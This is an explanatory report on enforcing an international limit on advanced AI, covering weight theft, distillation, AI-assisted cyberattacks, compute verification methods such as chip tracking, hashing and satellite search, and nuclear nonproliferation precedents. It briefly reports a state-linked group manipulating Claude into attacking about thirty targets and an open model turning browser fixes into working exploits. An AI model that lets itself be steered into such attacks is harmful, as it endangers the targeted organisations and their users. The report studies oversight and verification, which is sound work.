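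No theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known, though a company might not detect a theft or might not disclose it. The known leaks came from people who had legitimate access. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. In 2024 a customer's employee leaked a model from the French company Mistral. Other AI secrets have been stolen. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China.

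In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under twelve hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations, and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk. The weights were evidently better protected than the business systems, but a small start-up's success against those systems gives reason to worry that a state with thousands of hackers and several years to try could steal the weights.

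### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers so that it imitates the teacher. They don't need the teacher's weights, because they can query it through their own or someone else's account.

In its 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek measured how well a smaller model performs after training on R1's answers. It collected about 800,000 examples, mostly worked answers from R1, and used them to train a much smaller model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. The smaller model then scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics contest, close to R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model directly with reinforcement learning, it scored only 47%.

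If those examples averaged 5,000 fragments of text and the training went through them twice, it took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in under three days. The draft treaty's supervision begins at more than six times that much computing, so inspectors who looked only at the size of training runs would have no reason to notice. But these figures exclude the student model's compute-intensive basic training, which Alibaba had already done.

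American developers say that Chinese companies have distilled their models on a large scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens (fragments of text) at $25 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $800,000 in total, a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model.

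DeepSeek denies part of this. It told the scientists who reviewed its R1 paper for the journal Nature that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text that other AI systems wrote. The denial addresses OpenAI's accusation about R1, but not Anthropic's later one about Claude.

The White House stepped up its own accusations in July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese report on work by the analyst firm RedMonk, explains that developers complain of broken terms of service rather than copyright infringement because copyright law for models is unsettled. A developer can cancel the account of a customer who breaks its terms, but it can't undo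 the training of a model that has already been distilled.

How much the Chinese companies gained from distillation is disputed. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thinks that distillation from Claude clearly explains some of that model's performance, but nowhere near all of it. With 2.8 trillion weights, Kimi K3 was the largest open model so far, and its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index exactly matched the earlier trend for Chinese models. This is compatible with DeepSeek's experiment. A company that can already train a huge model has less to gain from distillation than a small group with a modest one, so distillation probably matters most for the weaker outsiders whom chip controls would otherwise stop.

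### What have outsiders done with these models?

The best evidence of misuse comes from cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The attackers combine software meant for testing a client's defences with cheap open models, or with access to closed models from illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was "new or novel" and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of what it had seen. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

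The NCSC did not say how many of the attackers used open models and how many used resold access to closed ones, so nobody can tell from its figures how much publishing models contributed to the attacks. States use open models too. The NCSC has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining them instead of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

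Closed models can also be misused. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it suspected of working for the Chinese state had manipulated Claude into attacking about thirty targets, a few of them successfully (Bloomberg Government, *Why Are Cyberattacks on the Rise?*, 2026). But Anthropic could see the activity on its service and closed the accounts. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, no company would have been in a position to notice.

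So far, the spread of models has increased the number of attacks more than it has changed what attackers can do, but that may not last. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. In December, after its calm November post, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, about progress in frontier models. If open models continue to trail frontier models by the same amount of time, they will have those abilities during 2027.

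### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open models argue first that they give more people access to AI. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, points to a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and to East African farmers who can use their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal. No large company had much reason to serve either group. People who own a copy of a model also keep it if a supplier raises its prices or a government intervenes. The Hindustan Times article reports that the US government's unpredictable decisions about who may use the best American models were pushing customers towards Chinese open ones.

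Publication also lets outside researchers study a model directly instead of relying on its maker's account. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, which includes the training data and code. Mozilla counted sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data, so researchers still cannot examine everything that went into these models.

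Open models can also help defenders. When hackers attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, it tried to get help from closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. @IT reports that Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead. In July 2026, an open letter against restrictions on open models gathered 235 signatories in its first week, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. Several of the signatories sell chips or cloud services that open models need.

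The argument that publishing weights spreads power to more people is harder to dismiss. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would gain power over their own country, and a milder form of this concern applies to any capability that only three or four companies hold. Publishing weights also gives countries without their own AI companies a reason to accept limits on the most advanced AI, since they would not be giving up the technology altogether.

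These are good reasons to publish a model only if the world can withstand its misuse, and the NCSC's findings suggest that this has been true of most open models so far. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, the harm from one such pandemic would outweigh the benefit to honest users. A developer also has to decide before release, when it knows least about what people will do with the model, and it can't undo the release afterwards.

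### Spreading a capability and advancing it

Vinge feared that if careful developers held back, someone else would build superintelligence first. A developer that relies on copying can't be first. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, the best closed models keep making new tasks possible, and open models then make those tasks cheap while remaining in "perpetual catch-up". Downloading, stealing or distilling today's models can't give anyone a superintelligence, because nobody has built one.

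A copied model speeds up development because its owner can skip most of the basic training and put scarce chips into improving the model, or use it to help with research. Moonshot and DeepSeek show that a company can copy some things and invent others. But going beyond the frontier still takes experiments, skilled people and far more computing than running a model does.

The danger from copying therefore depends on what the agreement permits. If it forbids everyone from building superintelligence, there is none to steal, and outsiders have to do the remaining development themselves. If it allows a few licensed developers to build one under supervision, a single theft could give an outsider a finished superintelligence, and the developers would need to reach the fifth of RAND's security levels before they began.

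## Could a secret project be found?

An outsider that trains its own model needs chips, electricity and people, and any of these can give it away. Inspectors enforcing an agreement would have three jobs:

- confirm that the data centres they know about do only what the rules allow
- find any data centres that nobody has declared
- find out whether anyone is doing forbidden research.

Known data centres are the easiest to check because inspectors can visit them. Undeclared sites get much harder to find as they get smaller. Forbidden research can require so little equipment that it may stay secret unless someone involved reveals it.

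### Following chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips, while fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced chips. Inspectors would register each chip at the plant, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it arrived at a registered data centre. Owners would report every later sale or move. If the plants' and data centres' counts disagreed, chips would be missing.

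Tracking would work well for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge it technically feasible today, partly because governments could halt production at a handful of plants if it failed (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). But tracking new chips wouldn't cover those already sold. Researchers at Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave roughly a million unexplained.

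The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about AI, is more optimistic. It estimates that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips under Plan A, its proposed American-Chinese agreement, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The missing 1.5% would still be about 300,000 chips. They would be scattered among many owners, but a state that gathered one in thirty would have 10,000. If those were H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. The group's *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and disagreement among team members about them.

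Chips could also help prove their own location. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second shows that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. The proof is only as reliable as the chip's protection against tampering, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips secure enough to trust even if a leading state tries to tamper with them are at least two years away.

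American officials already use a cruder form of tracking, hiding trackers in some shipments of servers with Nvidia and AMD chips, according to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*. A tracker can show that a shipment went to the wrong country, but not what anyone did with the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspection of data centres as relatively established too, and suggests using export controls to rehearse the checks that a treaty would need.

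### Inside a declared data centre

Inspectors at a declared site compare the owner's list of chips with what is in the racks. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the list has 10,000 chips or 100,000. Cameras and seals show whether chips leave between visits.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour. The most demanding form, which combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

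Counting chips doesn't show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check. Three are technical: security features built into chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually verify compliance on its own, but nobody has yet built many of the technical ones or seriously tried to defeat them.

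Inspectors can use these technical methods to account for chip time. They multiply the number of chips by the hours in a period, subtract the work that the owner can prove, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days. If inspectors can confirm 99% of that, the remaining 72,000 chip-hours are enough for about 10^23 FLOP. In ten months, the unexplained 1% adds up to the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors can therefore tolerate a small percentage of unexplained use at a small site, but not at a very large one.

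To prove what the chips did, the owner can keep a record of everything that went in and out and give inspectors only a "hash" of each record, a short code computed from the data. Any change to the data would change the code, but the code doesn't reveal the data. Inspectors later pick records at random, and the owner re-runs the calculations behind them on a secure machine to show that the results match. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing an owner who misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

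An inspector who re-runs a calculation may get a slightly different answer because chips can round numbers differently, and might mistake the difference for cheating. In June 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* showed that software can predict and reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya and colleagues have also specified a device that would record hashes of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The device is meant to make it infeasible to send out the results of a secret calculation unnoticed, though it would not directly prevent the calculation. Its designers expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration model.

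Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips without access to anyone's code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. At 10 megabytes a second, a page of text can be sent in less than a thousandth of a second, but a full set of corrections for a model with a trillion weights takes about 28 hours, even at one byte per weight. Training methods that exchange less data would reduce the effect, so slower connections would delay forbidden training more reliably than they would prevent it.

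As a last resort, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think declared sites can be controlled even if the technical checks work poorly. But switching the chips off also prevents all the permitted work they could have done, so better checks would mainly make an agreement easier to accept.

### What inspections expose

Records of what a data centre does contain customers' data, business secrets and sometimes military secrets, which inspections could expose. Hashes reduce this risk because the owner keeps the records. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes re-running the sampled records in a sealed environment that releases only an answer in a format both sides have agreed. The owner must then trust that nothing else gets out, and the inspector must trust that the answer is genuine.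 Baker and colleagues add that verification could concentrate power in whoever runs it, especially if the same equipment can shut chips down. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

The cost of monitoring is a smaller concern. In their summary of an interview about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion and say monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

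### The first pilots

In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and re-runs some of the chips' work. The pilot has no results yet.

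Amodo Design has also tried out a way to prove that a machine's memory is empty, described in *Memory Wipes*. An inspector sends enough random numbers to fill the memory and then asks for them back. If the operator can return them all, the memory has no room for anything else, such as a half-trained model. Amodo wants this to take minutes. Its first experiments, on a tray of H200s, were harder than the theory suggests, partly because users can't see how the hardware stores data. A small part of the memory may be impossible to wipe.

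The start-up Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, with sixteen H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* explains that the institute's experts will attack the system without showing Lucid their plan in advance, and that the results will be published even if they are bad. So far Lucid has published targets, one of which is to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10%. At a site with 10,000 H100s, an error that size could conceal a 10^24 FLOP run in a single month, so power readings alone would not be enough there.

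Lucid writes that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a progress report in which Amodo rates physical security, audits and the security of the machines used to re-run work as "not on track". The equipment probably won't be ready for a treaty for a few years, but inspectors, cameras and off switches are available now.

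### Looking for undeclared sites

None of that equipment helps at a site nobody has reported. Satellites are the obvious way to search for one, since they need no permission from the country below. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that images with half-metre resolution can show large halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment. Its case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, found that company announcements did not always match what was on the ground. Satellite images can't show the chips inside, so they can indicate that a building is probably a large data centre, but not that it is training a model.

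Cooling is the most useful clue. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site a tenth as large needs the sort of equipment found at hospitals and hotels. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed every one below. That is one study with only four small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better.

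The table compares what satellites can pick out with how quickly each site could train a model, at the chip speed assumed earlier.

| H100s at one site | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | What satellite images show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 79 years | Nothing distinctive |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Cooling like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | Unusually heavy cooling |
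| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | A very large industrial site |

So satellites are well suited to detecting runs of 10^26 FLOP but not violations of the draft treaty's limit, which a site a tenth of the detectable size could break in a month. Better training methods will also reduce the size of the site needed to reach a given capability. These figures assume that the owner doesn't try to hide the site. If the owner does, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips with full confidence, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

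Electricity records provide a separate clue, because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the method works only if the utility shares its records. By one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and between 10,000 and 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. Inspectors could visit every site above 10 megawatts. If they screened 10,000 smaller sites with a test that wrongly flagged 1%, they would have 100 false leads to follow, even if there were no real violations.

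Public searches have located only part of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's map of data centres accounted for an estimated 15% of the AI computing delivered worldwide by November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites, so the other 85% isn't necessarily secret. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI computing sits in large data centres that their owners could declare.

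### Research that fits in a small room

A ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites Peter Barnett's finding that developers needed the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

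However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a serious project will sooner or later need more chips and become easier to notice. Scher also guesses that criminal penalties would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its former level, since most people and investors obey the law.

Scher lists 28 possible measures. Five of them aim to discourage or prevent violations, not to detect them.

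| Aim | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Monitor declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Check declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, screening of requests to AI models |
| Keep capabilities from spreading | 3 | Protection of research methods and of models able to do AI research |

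Some methods of finding a secret project are much closer to ready than others. Governments could start interviews, whistleblower schemes and ordinary intelligence work almost at once. Resident auditors have a precedent, since the American nuclear regulator has kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Checks on what chips are doing need more development, and lie detectors remain scientifically doubtful, even though American intelligence agencies use them on their own staff.

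Reviewing training runs at declared sites can also make secret projects harder. A secret team may discover a better method with a few chips, but it needs many more to build a powerful model with it. Most chips are at declared sites, and if inspectors check the code of every large run there, they can stop the team from using its discovery at those sites, so it would need a large secret site as well.

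AI itself may weaken many of these methods. Research now takes chips and rare experts, and experts can talk, resign or attract attention by changing jobs. Once AI systems can do the research, a project may need only the chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem, and expects them to matter more if AI can do the research before an agreement is in place.

### People who talk

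Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. A whistleblower can reveal things that satellite images don't show, including what a project is for. Suppose each person who knows about a project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is about 10% with ten people, 63% with a hundred, and over 99% with five hundred.

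Governments can raise those odds. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for reporting secret AI projects, with asylum for informants and their families. But a secret project's leaders choose workers for loyalty, and some of those workers will believe that their country's survival depends on the project. The odds for people on such a project may therefore be far below 1%.

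Inspectors can interview staff to check whether people who should know the same facts give consistent accounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors this right. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent by intercepting communications, following money and recruiting informants. Their findings are harder to use in public, because an agency that shows its evidence may expose its source, and if it withholds the evidence, other governments have reason to doubt its claims.

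### Five chances at 20%

Several sources together can be likely to expose a secret project even if each one is unreliable. Suppose five sources, such as satellites, chip records, electricity data, foreign intelligence and whistleblowers, each have a 20% chance of exposing a project in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 67%. Over three years, that chance rises to about 96%.

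Real sources are not independent. A project disciplined enough to keep its staff quiet is probably also careful about its purchases and buildings. Suppose half of all projects are careful, and each source has a 5% chance a year of exposing a careful project and a 35% chance of exposing a careless one. The average is still 20%, but the chance that at least one source succeeds within a year falls to 56%. After three years it is 77%, because nearly every careless project has been found but almost half of the careful ones have not. Two agencies may also be relying on the same informant, which makes them effectively one source.

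Dependence between the searches can also make detection more likely. Analysts can use a rumour from an engineer to decide where to point a satellite, and inspectors can cite a strange electricity bill as a reason to ask for an interview. A combined search could therefore do better than five separate ones. Nobody has measured any of these chances for AI projects, so the 67% figure illustrates how evidence accumulates and is not a forecast.

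A secret project also has to be found in time. A 67% chance of detection within a year is only about 9% within a month, and 1,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. But the final run takes up only a small part of a project's time. Its leaders must first obtain the chips, prepare a site, recruit people and run experiments, all of which can attract notice.

Several weak signs can also point to the same wrong conclusion. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 based on intelligence about weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. An agreement on AI needs a way to settle suspicions before anyone acts on them, such as a right to visit the suspected site at short notice.

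### A state's project and a small group's

A state's project is likely to leave more evidence. If it aims for the frontier, it needs thousands of chips, megawatts of power and probably hundreds of people, and foreign intelligence agencies will be looking for it. But the state controls its territory, so it can refuse inspectors, close its airspace to surveillance aircraft and punish informants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore calls for checks that make a forbidden run at least a hundred times slower.

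A small group leaves little evidence but has no such protection. In a country that follows the agreement, police can search its premises, and chip sellers and cloud companies can report its orders. It is also slow. Sixteen H100s would need five years to reach the draft treaty's limit, and even a 5% chance of discovery each year adds up to 23% over that time. Better training methods shorten the wait and so reduce the chance of discovery. Such a group is much harder to stop in a country whose government is unwilling to look for it.

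The difficult case between these two is a state that protects a site of a few thousand chips. A site with 3,000 H100s would be too small for satellite images to reveal reliably, yet it could reach the draft treaty's limit in about ten days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than two and a half years, and inspectors would depend mainly on informants and foreign intelligence to find the site before then.

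## What does the nuclear record show, and does it apply to AI?

Governments have tried for eighty years to keep nuclear weapons from one another, and no other technology has such a long record of international rules and of countries that stayed outside them. People in the AI industry often cite this record with approval. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a model for AI.

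### From the Baruch Plan to a smaller bargain

The first plan for controlling nuclear weapons was also the most ambitious, and it failed. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American proposal to the new United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all nuclear work that could lead to a bomb, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their weapons first, and it refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

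The order of steps in either plan would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

By 1963 Britain and France had the bomb too, and President Kennedy told a news conference that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have it in the 1970s. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, surprised both superpowers and pushed them to work together, as Bressler (2021) recounts in *Has the nuclear nonproliferation treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons?*, written for the American think tank CSIS. The superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970.

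The treaty lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon by 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons but requires them to pursue disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections, and in return gets access to civilian nuclear technology. *Is the NPT unraveling?* attributes the disarmament promise to a common belief at the time that other states were unlikely to abstain forever while a select group kept the bomb. The five have made little progress on disarmament. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

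This bargain let the superpowers keep what they already had. A ban on superintelligence would require the United States and China to forgo the technology themselves, so in that respect it is closer to Baruch's plan than to the treaty that succeeded. It would at least avoid the quarrel over who disarms first, because nobody has a superintelligence to give up.

### How much material must inspectors not miss?

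Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power stations use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, and weapons use about 90%. The other bomb material, plutonium, forms inside reactors, and a state has to separate it chemically from the spent fuel. Producing one of these materials is the hardest part of building a bomb, so inspectors track them by the kilogram.

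Ordinary members of the treaty must declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors compare the records with the material on site, take measurements, and leave seals and cameras between visits. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, accept inspections only of particular items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their facilities inspectors may examine.

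The IAEA plans its visits around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%. Inspectors try to visit often enough that nobody can divert this much between visits. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Moore adds that adopting this figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, which the underfunded agency could hardly afford. Other critics want both amounts cut by a factor of about eight, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

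The limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to do for AI what the significant quantity does for uranium. But better bomb designs can reduce the uranium needed only so far, because physics sets a minimum. If the significant quantity is eight times too high today, as the IAEA's harshest critics think, it will still be roughly eight times too high in ten years. The computing needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of eight in about two years if methods improve threefold a year, and in fourteen months if they improve sixfold. A FLOP limit that was exactly right when negotiated would therefore soon be eight times too high.

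Export controls add a second barrier. In 1971 a group of exporting states chaired by Claude Zangger began drawing up a "trigger list" of materials and equipment that they would export only under inspection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar list and another for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. According to the IAEA, which belongs to neither group, Zangger's list spells out what the treaty requires of its members when they export nuclear goods.

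### Three states that never signed

India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they broke no promise under it. India tested a device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India tested again in 1998 and faced American sanctions, most of which lasted about three years. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rule against nuclear sales to countries without full inspections.

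Pakistan started its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, soon after losing a war to India. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over the programme, then resumed it because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. It cut off aid again in 1990, after those forces had left. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India.

By 1960, American intelligence had discovered the reactor that Israel was building in the Negev desert with French help. American scientists visited the reactor during the 1960s, but the Israelis hid the underground plant that separated plutonium. In 1986 a former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper. Israel has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and has faced almost no penalties for building it.

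Other governments knew much about all three programmes years before they had to treat the countries as nuclear powers. They held back mostly because they cared more about other interests, such as keeping an ally in a war or a large trading partner. A government outside an AI agreement might be treated the same way if it mattered enough to the United States or China.

But some countries that stayed out of the treaty later joined it. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all had weapons programmes while they were outside it, and all three joined in the 1990s. France and China, which had also refused at first, joined in 1992.

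### Iraq's hidden programme and the inspectors' response

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq then put far more people and money into secret uranium enrichment. Inspectors kept visiting Iraq's declared sites and reported nothing wrong. The scale of the programme came out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. CSIS records that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than one significant quantity. It also records that experts later thought Iraq might have been less than a year from a test.

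The inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but not whether they were complete, which is much harder to check. The agency changed its rules over the next six years, ending with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places, including some where no nuclear material should be. Inspectors also began wiping surfaces for dust, since a few particles can show that somebody has enriched uranium in a building. By 2021, 133 countries had the protocol in force or had agreed to it.

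A state can refuse the protocol, as Syria did. The agency largely missed a Syrian reactor at Al-Kibar, which Israel destroyed from the air in 2007. But in Iraq, inspectors who returned before the 2003 invasion correctly found no active weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, so governments may not believe even a good inspection system.

The obvious AI parallel to Iraq is a state whose declared data centres pass every check while it trains a forbidden model at a site nobody has visited. Inspectors would have no good equivalent of dust samples, because a chip leaves no trace in the air or soil of what it computed.

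### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Within months, their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to show them two waste sites, and in 1993 it announced it would leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its reactor in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the Americans accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions and tightened them repeatedly, but North Korea had carried out five more tests by 2017.

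The inspectors did their job in this case. Other governments knew what North Korea was doing, but they found no offer it would accept and no threat worth the risk of a war next to Seoul. North Korea remains the only country to have withdrawn from the treaty, and Bressler notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. That is a real achievement, though it also shows why a determined state would want to leave before finishing a weapon.

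The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. That warning is useful for nuclear weapons, because North Korea took more than three years from withdrawal to its first test. The same clause would give much less protection in an AI agreement. A state that already had 10,000 H100 chips in a declared data centre could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP within three days of expelling the inspectors. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about ten months. If an agreement allows large data centres for permitted work, the other members need some way to disable the chips when a member withdraws.

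### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took home designs for Urenco's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium-235, and the names of the firms that made the parts. Pakistan built its bomb partly with this knowledge. Khan then sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya through workshops and trading companies in Malaysia, Dubai and several European countries.

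Western intelligence agencies spent years penetrating Khan's network. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port, and in December Libya gave up its programme and let inspectors in. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him and never let foreign investigators question him. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540*, which requires states to control private suppliers.

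Khan's customers got very different results from similar goods. Iran based its first centrifuges on his design and eventually ran thousands of them. Libya bought parts for years, and a weapon design, but never enriched a useful amount of uranium because it lacked the engineers to build a plant. Stolen AI training methods would probably also help a country with chips and skilled staff far more than one without them. Stolen weights would be worse, since they are the finished model.

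### Iran, before and after the bombs

Iranian exiles revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and IAEA reports from 2003 described the programme in detail. Years of sanctions led to an agreement in 2015, under which Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and accepted unusually close inspection. American officials said this lengthened Iran's "breakout time" from two or three months to about a year. Breakout time is the time between deciding to break the rules and having the forbidden capability, which the officials took to be enough uranium for one bomb. Inspectors confirmed that Iran was keeping the deal, but the United States left it in 2018. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, which takes well over nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

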